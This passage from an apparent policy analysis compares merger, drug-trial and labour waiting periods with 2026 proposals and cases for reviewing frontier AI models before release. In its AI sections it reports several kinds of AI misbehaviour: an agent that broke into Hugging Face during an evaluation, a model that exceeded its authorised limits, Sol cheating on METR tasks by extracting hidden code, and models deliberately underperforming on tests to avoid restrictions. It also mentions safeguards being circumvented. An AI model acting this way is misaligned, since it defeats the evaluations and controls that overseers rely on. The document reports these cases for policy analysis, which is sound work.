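2. They then usually wait 30 days, or 15 for a sale in bankruptcy or a cash tender offer (a public offer to buy a company's shares for cash). Officials can end the wait early if the companies ask.
3. If one of the agencies needs to know more, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies can't complete the deal until both have largely complied and a further period, usually 30 days, has passed.
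4. If the agency has taken no action by then, the deal may go ahead. To block it against the companies' wishes, officials have to go to court.

In the year to September 2025, companies submitted 3,851 filings for 2,006 deals. The agencies could issue a second request in 1,944 of these deals. Of those 1,944, they opened an initial investigation into 189 (9.7 percent) and issued second requests for 41 (2.1 percent). They took action against 18 mergers that year, including 16 that companies had notified. Some companies abandoned or restructured their deals, and others agreed to sell part of the business or fought the case in court.

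The wait after a second request has no fixed length, because the companies decide how quickly to comply. Officials may stop having concerns about the deal before the companies have handed everything over. Even then, Petrizzi and Johnson of the FTC explain, the companies can't complete the deal unless the agency ends the wait early.

The earlier model needs one more term to describe this design. If the short wait costs each case w, the net benefit per case is

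pqb − w − s − [pq + (1 − p)f]c,

where c is now the cost of the longer review. Suppose that the first 30 days cost each of 2,000 deals $100,000, that a longer review costs each of 40 deals $10 million, and that officials stop or improve 16 harmful deals. Leaving aside officials' salaries, the total is $600 million, or $37.5 million for each harmful deal. That is about 3 percent of the average value of a notified deal in 2025. A long review of every deal would cost $20 billion. The costs are invented, but the numbers of deals are close to the real ones, and they show how much a regulator can save by keeping the universal part short.

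It is hard to tell how well officials choose which deals to investigate. The law firm Akin (2026) found that official statements covered only a fraction of the extended investigations known to have closed in 2025, so outsiders often don't learn why officials dropped a case. The filing statistics also don't record how many harmful mergers passed after 30 days. Researchers would have to track prices and quality after the mergers that officials let through to estimate that number.

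### Routine filings and deals below the threshold

Critics object that routine filings take up staff time that officials could spend on dangerous mergers, since about 98 percent of notified deals never receive a second request. In 2021 the number of notified deals more than doubled, from 1,637 to 3,520. Second requests rose from 48 to 66, but their share of eligible deals fell from 3.0 to 1.9 percent, and then to 1.6 percent in 2022. Officials may have lacked the time to investigate more deals, or the additional deals may have been less worrying.

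Officials can end the wait early for harmless deals. They granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early clearance in 2016, but only eight of 2,983 from 2022 through 2024, and 265 of 911 in 2025. Without early clearance, companies have to wait the full 30 days even if their deal raises no concerns.

More information might help officials sort deals faster. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a form that required companies to give more detail about their structure and markets. A federal court struck it down a year later, and the agencies went back to accepting the old form while the FTC appealed. The agencies consider the old form, now nearly 50 years old, inadequate for modern mergers. But extra questions burden every company that files, including the great majority whose deals are harmless.

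A higher filing threshold would reduce the routine work too. In 2025, deals worth less than $300 million made up 28 percent of eligible deals but drew only four of the 41 second requests. The 19 deals worth more than $10 billion also drew four. Exempting deals below $300 million would have spared 542 pairs of companies the wait, but officials might never have heard of the four deals that drew second requests.

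Any threshold gives companies a reason to keep a deal just below it, perhaps by moving part of the price into a separate contract. Companies don't file these deals, so filings can't be used to count them. The 2025 figures are consistent with some avoidance, since companies notified 61 deals worth less than $150 million and 286 worth between $150 million and $200 million. The threshold was $119.5 million until February and $126.4 million afterwards, so the first band was about half as wide as the second and would have contained roughly 150 deals if they were evenly spread. But one year's figures in such broad bands are weak evidence.

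Officials can challenge a merger of any size, but they have to find out about it first, and they may be too late. The FTC alleged that Edwards Lifesciences completed its purchase of one company developing a new heart valve the day before it agreed to buy another. A court stopped the second purchase, but by then Edwards already owned the first.

### Thirty days before a drug trial

Before giving people an experimental drug, a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) generally has to send the Food and Drug Administration an application. Under FDA policy, the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, or sooner if the agency says the trial may begin. A clinical hold is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one already under way. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) prohibits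 the sponsor from giving the drug to participants while a planned trial is on hold.

In fiscal year 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9 percent, on hold within 30 days. More than half of the held applications became active within a year. The most common reason for a hold was a problem with the drug's chemistry or manufacturing, followed by clinical concerns and then animal test results. Sponsors could probably have avoided many of these holds by following the FDA's published guidelines.

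Holds have since become more common. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* reports that the drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, about a third of them partial, up from 234 in 2018. But the 2022 total appears to include trials already under way, so it doesn't show that first applications had become riskier.

The holds that companies announce tend to have different causes. Of 39 announced holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxicity, and these took a median of 74 days to resolve. Among 33 announced holds on cell and gene therapies between 2020 and 2022, the most common trigger was a harmful reaction or a patient's death. By the time researchers stopped counting, the FDA had lifted about 80 percent of these 33 holds, taking an average of 6.2 months to do so. Companies may be more likely to announce serious holds, so these durations may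 not be typical.

During the wait before a drug trial, the FDA can find a badly made drug or a worrying result in animals, but not a side effect that appears only in people. For those side effects, it relies on its power to suspend the trial later. That power also makes it easier to defend letting trials begin by default, even though sales need approval first. A trial exposes a limited number of people, whom doctors watch closely, while sales may expose millions.

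### Railway and airline disputes

In a labour dispute, the union and the employer openly disagree, and an investigation may not settle their disagreement. A compulsory wait postpones the strike while they bargain.

The Railway Labor Act of 1926 covers railways and airlines. A federal agency, the National Mediation Board, first tries to help the employer and the union agree on a contract. If it fails and either side refuses arbitration, both must wait 30 days before a strike or a lockout, in which the employer keeps the workers out. If a stoppage threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transport, the President may appoint an emergency board. According to the National Mediation Board's *Presidential Emergency Boards*, this generally delays a stoppage for 60 days. The emergency board has 30 of those days to report, and it usually recommends terms for a settlement.

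In a 2011 freight rail dispute, the parties reached agreement without a strike, but only after several extensions of the final wait (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In the next freight dispute, in 2022, Congress imposed the emergency board's recommendations to prevent a strike (Congressional Research Service, *The Railway Labor Act and Congressional Action*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, counts 18 interventions by Congress in railway disputes. A side that expects Congress to impose terms it likes has less reason to compromise during the wait.

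Commuter railways have a longer procedure, with up to two emergency boards and 240 days of delay in total. It did not prevent a strike at the Long Island Rail Road in May 2026. Five unions had reportedly sought raises of 16 percent over four years, while the railway offered 9.5 percent over three. Trains' *Second Presidential Emergency Board finds for unions in dispute with LIRR* reports that the first board recommended 14 percent over four years and a lump sum of $3,000. The railway's parent agency rejected that recommendation. According to Presidential Emergency Board 254's *PEB 254 Report* (2026), the second board had to choose the more reasonable final offer. It chose the unions' offer.

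The strike lasted three and a half days. The Teamsters (2026), whose members include the railway's drivers, called the outcome a victory, while City Journal's *Hochul's Measured Victory in the LIRR Strike* (2026) credited New York's governor with a modest one. City Journal gives the reported terms as a 14.7 percent raise over slightly more than four years and a $3,000 lump sum. The first board's 14 percent was a simple sum of yearly raises that would compound to about 14.7 percent, so the two sides seem to have settled on almost exactly what that board had recommended seven months earlier. The board had apparently found terms both sides could accept, but the waiting period did not get them to agree.

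### The 80-day injunction

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 covers most other private employers. LeRoy and Johnson's *Death by Lethal Injunction* notes that the Act bars unions from striking for new terms during a 60-day notice period. The Act allows a further 80-day delay only for strikes and lockouts that affect all or much of an industry and that, in the President's opinion, would "imperil the national health or safety".

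The Congressional Research Service's *The UPS-Teamsters Labor Dispute and Taft-Hartley’s National Emergency Provisions* (2023) sets out the steps. The President appoints a board of inquiry to report on the facts, and may then have the Attorney General ask a federal court for an injunction to stop the strike. If the parties haven't settled after 60 days, the board reports on their positions. Workers then vote on the employer's final offer within 15 days. If they reject it, the strike may resume once the court lifts the injunction.

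The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Emergency Disputes* (1969) covers the 29 disputes in which Presidents used this procedure between 1947 and 1968. Courts granted injunctions in 25 of them. No strike followed the end of the injunction in 18 of the 25, and six of the seven strikes that did follow were at Atlantic and Gulf ports. Presidents have now used the procedure 37 times, and workers went ahead with a strike in nine of those disputes, according to Transport Topics' *Why Biden Says He Won't Invoke Taft-Hartley in Port Strike*.

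These figures don't show that the injunctions caused the settlements. Strikes usually end in an agreement sooner or later, and the records include no similar emergencies without an injunction for comparison.

The compulsory vote seems to have achieved little. By 1968 workers had voted on 15 final offers and rejected all 12 for which there was an official result. At the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory in 1948, workers there voted 771 to 26 against the offer, then reached an agreement with their employer four days after the injunction ended. Workers who expect a better offer later have good reason to vote no, and an employer who expects a no vote has little reason to make its best offer beforehand.

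An injunction can also favour one side. A strike is a union's main way to put pressure on an employer, and an 80-day interruption gives the employer time to earn money and build up stocks. LeRoy and Johnson argue that injunctions seriously harmed strong unions in steel, shipping and the docks, which nearly always lost their strikes and did worse in bargaining. They also link President Carter's attempt to stop a coal strike in 1978 with a wider decline in strikes, because large strikes fell by 26 percent that year. Their own figures make this doubtful. Large strikes had jumped from 231 in 1976 to 298 in 1977, so the 1978 total of 219 was only slightly below the 1976 level, and the total rose to 235 in 1979.

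Presidents also use their discretion differently. George W. Bush used the procedure in 2002, when employers at West Coast ports locked out dockworkers. Joe Biden refused to use it in 2024, when 45,000 dockworkers shut down 36 ports a few weeks before an election. A labour expert quoted in Transport Topics said that Democrats could not risk alienating organised labour. A politician who decides which cases to delay may consider votes as well as danger.

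### Defaults and staffing

| | Short wait | Longer delay | Purpose | If officials do nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Usually 30 days | Until the companies comply with a second request, then usually 30 days | Investigation | The deal may go ahead |
| New drug trial | 30 days | Until the FDA lifts a hold | Investigation | The trial may begin, but a hold stays in force |
| Railway or airline dispute | 30 days | Usually 60 more days | Bargaining | A strike or lockout may begin |
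| Other labour dispute | 60 days' notice | Up to 80 days under an injunction | Bargaining | A strike or lockout may begin or resume |

The FDA has more power during its 30-day wait than the merger agencies have during theirs. It can block a trial by its own order until the sponsor has satisfied the agency. Merger officials can only postpone a deal, and must persuade a judge to prevent it.

The merger agencies can seek penalties of up to $53,088 a day from companies that don't wait. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million after the FTC alleged that the buyers had taken over much of the target's daily business too early. In the year to September 2025, companies made 31 late filings for deals they had already completed. Officials generally don't seek penalties for a first, accidental failure to file if the company corrects it promptly.

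Staff shortages do the most damage when officials need the waiting period to investigate. In 2013, the FDA's drug centre received an average of 27 first applications a week and had 30 days to review each one. If it had fallen behind, trials could have started without a proper check. Waiting periods for bargaining depend less on officials, because the two sides can negotiate without them. The National Mediation Board's *NMB Annual Report FY2025* (2025) puts the President's proposed 2026 budget for the board at $14.3 million, with the equivalent of 40 full-time staff to deal with disputes on all the country's railways and airlines.

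If busy officials can extend the wait, they do not have to let a doubtful case through. But they may also extend it when their only problem is a lack of staff, and the delay then harms the companies.

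## Rules, bills and actual delays before AI releases

American companies must wait before completing a large merger or starting a drug trial, but no federal law makes an AI developer wait before releasing a model. At the start of December 2026, the government still relied on a voluntary review, though members of Congress had proposed several stricter schemes. Developers and officials had nevertheless delayed or withdrawn some of the year's most capable models.

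### The order and its 30 days

Voluntary testing began before the order. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to examine major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

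The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes an earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 with 90 days of mandatory testing, which the administration scrapped in May. Some companies had sought a limit of 14 days. The final order, which President Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days and lets developers decide whether to take part.

The text in the Federal Register gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified test of cyber capabilities and a framework for working with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models are "covered". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it next.

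The 30 days end when those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the total delay could be much longer than a month. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum and a developer that offers a week's access still complies.

The test described in the order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

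The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval. If the review uncovers something alarming, officials can try to persuade the developer to withhold the model, but they would need a power from another law to compel it.

The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. In the earlier model, the first two problems would reduce the screen's sensitivity and the third would reduce the benefit of delay. The order also provides no new money, so the agencies must do the work within existing budgets.

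### A framework that few people have seen

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. During the 30 days, the framework limits which employees can use the model and requires that it stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who has access. Officials reportedly asked companies for versions as close as possible to the ones the companies planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes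 the results more relevant, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a problem without postponing the launch.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption covers Chinese open models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

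This exemption is hard to reconcile with the theory of irreversible decisions. A developer can't recall an open model once it is released, so reviewing it beforehand is more valuable than reviewing an equally capable closed model.

There are practical arguments for excluding open models. A voluntary American scheme has little influence over Chinese developers, so including open models might mainly have delayed American ones. Open models have also typically been less capable than the best closed ones, so reviewing closed models first can give officials some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. That argument weakens as the gap narrows, and The Straits Times reports that several Chinese open models now rival leading American systems.

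Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible framework by arguing that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. This is a good objection to writing a fixed list of tests into law, but a weaker one to requiring notice or a minimum wait, since lawmakers can set the number of days and let experts update the tests.

De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that reviewing frontier models is reasonable, but she objects to the secrecy. She points out that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified, so a company could tell in advance whether the rules applied to it. Companies can aim just below a published threshold, as some merging companies may do, but a secret one makes it hard for outsiders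 to check whether officials treat competitors alike.

De Mooy also says that about 100 organisations had early access to models in August, although nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. Early access gives a bank or a power company time to repair its software. It is also a commercial advantage over competitors who have to wait, so the choice of partners matters even if the review never delays anyone.

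### Bills that would require more

The main proposals differ in what triggers a review and what happens if officials run out of time. The order is included for comparison.

| Rule or bill | Trigger | Length | Reviewer | Power to block | On expiry | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days | NSA and other agencies | None | Release may go ahead | Targeted |
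| Warner's bill (S.5061) | Capabilities that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health | At least 21 days | NSA | None; the NSA's advice is voluntary | Release may go ahead | Targeted, with the same wait for every covered model |
| American AI Security Act | Commerce Department rules would define covered models | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Release may go ahead if the government misses its deadline | Combined |
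| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No routine wait; emergency orders last 45 or 90 days | Private assessors for the largest developers, then the Commerce Department | The department can suspend development, release or internal use | The order lapses, though the department can renew a final order on a new finding | Targeted |
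| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | No routine wait | Outside evaluators, then the Commerce Department | Only a federal judge can halt a model | Release goes ahead unless a judge has halted it | Targeted |

A rule can be targeted among AI models as a whole but universal within a smaller group. Senator Mark Warner's bill would not affect most AI products, but it would work like a universal wait for frontier models, because each one would have to be available to the NSA for 21 days even if the testers found nothing. The American AI Security Act is closer to merger review, with the same period for every covered model and a possible extension.

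On 29 September, opponents in the Senate blocked another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have set a 45-day period. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working that month on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

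The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, comes closest to a universal waiting period. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. The pause would not require evidence that a particular model was dangerous. It would have no fixed length, so disagreement in Congress about the agency could prolong it for years.

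### Deciding which models to review

Warner's bill covers models based on their capabilities. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a model counts if it performs well at dangerous tasks or if someone could modify it to do so. A new board at NIST would develop the tests. This definition is closely tied to the danger, but a developer has to test a model before it knows whether the law requires a test. A developer that tests badly, or stops testing early, may wrongly conclude that its model is exempt.

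The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, starts with the amount of computing power used to train a model. A developer knows this figure in advance and can't easily dispute it. But De Mooy notes that computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because more efficient training can produce the same abilities with less computing power.

Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, half the bill's threshold, and be just as dangerous. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) makes this problem worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. However, it counts computing used for both the original run and later training, which closes one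 loophole.

The FRONTIER Act would add a second check for "very large" developers, meaning companies that, over the previous three years, have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess its risks continuously. An assessor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

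An assessor that depends on the developer for income has a reason to be lenient, much as British crypto firms had a reason to make their customer tests easy. To counter this, the bill would revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This is a sensible incentive, but the penalty may come too late, because the leniency might be discovered only through a catastrophe.

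Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. He has a point about clearances, since private testers may never see secret intelligence on foreign hackers. But the NSA may lack capacity too, and his bill allows for this by letting a release go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

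### Blocking a release

Warner's bill would let the NSA examine a model but not block its release. The developer would have to give the NSA the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves) and the software needed to run it. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that release does not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill provides no way to settle disagreements about the results.

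Such a rule could still help. A developer may not know that its model can exploit a flaw in a particular power grid, and may gladly fix the problem once the NSA explains it. Officials would also have three weeks to warn the grid's operators. The bill would help much less if a developer knows about the danger and wants to release the model anyway.

Its penalty may not deter the largest companies either. A developer that failed to give access would be fined at least $100,000 a day, after a week's notice in which it could withdraw the model and comply. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the minimum fine would be less than 1 percent of its average daily revenue of about $13.7 million. Courts could impose more, and a public dispute with the NSA might cost the company more than the fine.

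The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much more power. The department could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to correct the problem. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the department could extend it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the department would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

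Under this bill, a restriction ends after 90 days unless officials renew it, whereas a clinical hold on a drug trial lasts until the Food and Drug Administration lifts it. The time limit protects a developer from officials who lose interest in the case but leave the restriction in place. However, a model could return to the market with the same flaw if the department was too busy or divided to renew the order.

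Anthropic's draft sets the highest threshold. According to Baker Botts, the government could seek to block a model only if the model might soon, and foreseeably, kill or badly injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts says that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on this scale. But the test concerns what a model might do soon, so past damage would not settle whether a judge should act.

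A court order takes time, and officials cannot seek one against a model they don't know about. Merger law avoids both problems by requiring companies to give notice and wait. Baker Botts's account mentions outside evaluators and public reports on new models, but no minimum wait before release. If the evaluators missed a danger and officials noticed it only on launch day, a judge could still halt a closed model, but an order against an open model would probably come too late.

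De Mooy wants every review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would prevent a supposedly temporary review from becoming an unexplained ban. The limit would work best alongside a power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, because without one, a developer that expects a bad result could wait for the period to end.

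### Harm before release

A waiting period before release also does not prevent accidents during development. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal evaluation, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least one of the models involved was not yet public.

Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to other people, and only incidents outside structured testing. So it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

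The FRONTIER Act would reach further because it lets the Commerce Department restrict a developer's internal use of a model. Pre-release review would be harder to extend to internal use. Developers create and test many versions of a model before choosing one to release, so a 30-day wait before each internal test would halt much of their work. A power to intervene in selected cases is more practical here, provided that someone notices the danger.

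### The position in December 2026

None of these bills had become law by the start of December. Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take over in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so new rules will need either President Trump's signature or substantial Republican support.

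Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety reports and outside audits. Her new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. She published a summary on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared a week later.

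### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of powerful models but does not make them wait for approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

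Since the threshold depends on training, the Commission should often hear about a model well before its release. It can ask questions during that time, and it can later order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The European approach therefore applies the same notice and safety duties to all the largest models and allows targeted intervention against a few. But it doesn't guarantee officials a fixed period to finish their work before the public gets access.

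### Claude Mythos Preview

The year's first prominent delay was voluntary. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An attacker with access to the model could have found them too.

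According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the partners were to strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. The delay therefore depended on how long repairs would take and apparently had no fixed end date. Anthropic later expanded the group of partners.

This was a targeted delay meant to give third parties time to prepare. It did not require Anthropic to reconsider the release or change the model. Its success should be judged by how many important flaws the partners repaired before attackers could find them, which the number of flaws discovered does not measure. Companies that were not partners also depended on someone else to warn them about flaws in their software.

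### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for two of its newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. De Mooy reports that the licence requirement shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

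Customers were already using the models, so this was a suspension rather than a delay before release, similar to a clinical hold on a drug trial already under way. It was targeted, applying to one company's models in response to a specific finding. Researchers have found ways around the safeguards of many AI models, so this finding was presumably more worrying because of what these models could do. The Congressional Research Service describes the case as involving a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

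The government published no criteria for shutting down the models and defined no process for restoring them, according to De Mooy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic needed the 19 days to repair the safeguards or to reach an agreement with officials. Businesses that relied on the models learned without warning that the government could shut the models off.

The lack of reasons is more troubling because the government and Anthropic were already in dispute. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Anthropic had sued. When the order came out, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. None of this shows that the suspension was retaliation, and the weak safeguards could explain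 it, but a written finding would have let others check the government's reasons.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would limit this kind of action. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval and prevent every other agency from suspending a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a limit because it just lost access to its own market for 19 days, but other developers would benefit too.

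### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group first and more widely about two weeks later. De Mooy attributes this to the informal process used while agencies were still designing the framework. In her view, the government applied pressure and developers probably decided that complying would hurt them less than resisting. If she is right, OpenAI did not choose freely, even though the decision was formally its own.

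No published finding explains what officials were looking for, whether they found anything or what OpenAI changed. De Mooy says the episode left undefined when the review period began, what could justify extending it and what would happen when it ended.

The staged release was targeted because it applied to one model. If officials expect the same of every leading model, it will become a universal waiting period for frontier releases, regardless of the results of the cyber capabilities test. Two weeks is a modest delay, but no one can estimate what it achieved without any findings. The early users may have reported serious problems, or the two weeks may have passed without any such reports.

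### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal.

This delay was also targeted, and OpenAI gave no public end date for it. The problem was the model's behaviour, which time alone would not fix. A compulsory 30-day wait would have helped only if someone had run similar tests in that time and OpenAI had then changed the model or abandoned the release.

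The case shows that a developer will sometimes act on bad results at considerable commercial cost. It provides little evidence of how often developers release a model despite such results, because those decisions rarely become public. An outside reviewer would be most useful in those cases.

### What the public record leaves out

All four delays were targeted, and none resulted from a law that set a waiting period for AI releases in advance. This may suggest that companies and officials can identify dangerous models without making every developer wait. But four well-known cases are not enough to estimate what share of dangerous models targeted review catches, since nobody has counted the ones it missed. Nor are they enough to estimate how often it delays safe models, because it is unclear whether the delays for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's suspended models were necessary.

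Merger officials publish the number of deals they receive, investigate and challenge each year. De Mooy proposes similar annual figures on how many AI models the government reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. Officials could publish these without revealing how the classified tests work. But according to De Mooy, the administration told the government's AI testing centre to stop publishing reports on the models it assesses days after President Trump signed the order.

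## How far the evidence carries over to AI releases

The Utah findings suggest an argument against making every AI developer wait. Most patients there were sure of their decision, and most AI releases are probably harmless, so a universal wait would hold up many safe releases to catch a few dangerous ones. Officials can instead test models to identify the risky ones, much as clinics can ask patients about their doubts.

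The argument needs three premises:

1. Dangerous releases are a small share of the total.
2. Tests can identify most of them before release.
3. For the other releases, delay costs more than it gains.

The Utah survey gave at least rough figures for all three premises. No comparable figures exist for AI, but evidence from 2026 is relevant to each.

### Why a developer's confidence proves little

A patient usually knows better than anyone else whether she is in doubt, and she lives with the result of her decision. An AI developer is an organisation whose staff may disagree. It can lose customers to a rival that releases first, and it puts much of the risk on other people.

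The developer also holds most of the information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law, accepts that companies have much of the technical expertise. It supports letting them design their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims.

A developer may be confident because it tested the model thoroughly, because it needs the revenue, or because it never looked for the problem. Competition makes a mistaken release more likely. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release its model.

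A developer's admission of doubt is better evidence than a statement of confidence, because admitting doubt goes against its interests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held back new models because its systems for detecting misuse were not yet good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Officials could reasonably treat such an admission as grounds for delay. But if every admission triggered a compulsory delay, developers would have a reason to stop recording their doubts, much as women might hide theirs from a clinic that made hesitant patients wait.

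### The share of releases that are dangerous

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) wrote that catastrophic harm from AI was still theoretical in August 2026. If none of the 375 releases caused a catastrophe, and all had the same chance of causing one, we can be 95 percent confident that this chance was below 0.8 percent.

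That limit still allows a large expected loss, since a 0.8 percent chance of $100 billion in damage works out to $800 million per release. The past releases are also weak evidence about future ones, because most came out before any model could find thousands of unknown software flaws, as Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026.

A test of raw ability may flag nearly all of the most capable models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as "High" in cyber capability and in biological and chemical capability, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The classification helps OpenAI decide which safeguards to add, but it can't show which of the three to delay. The danger of a release also depends on how well the safeguards work, so officials would have to test those too.

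### How reliable the tests are

METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do software tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

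| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A law that delayed every model with a time horizon above 50 hours would have delayed Sol under two of METR's three methods, but not under its usual one. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

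METR could at least see the cheating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. It warns that dangerous abilities could go undetected until a model is already in use. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less than Sol, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Testers can't rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems, which they don't get in a traditional evaluation before release. Johnson reports that Anthropic has since given METR and other outside evaluators "employee-like access" to its models.

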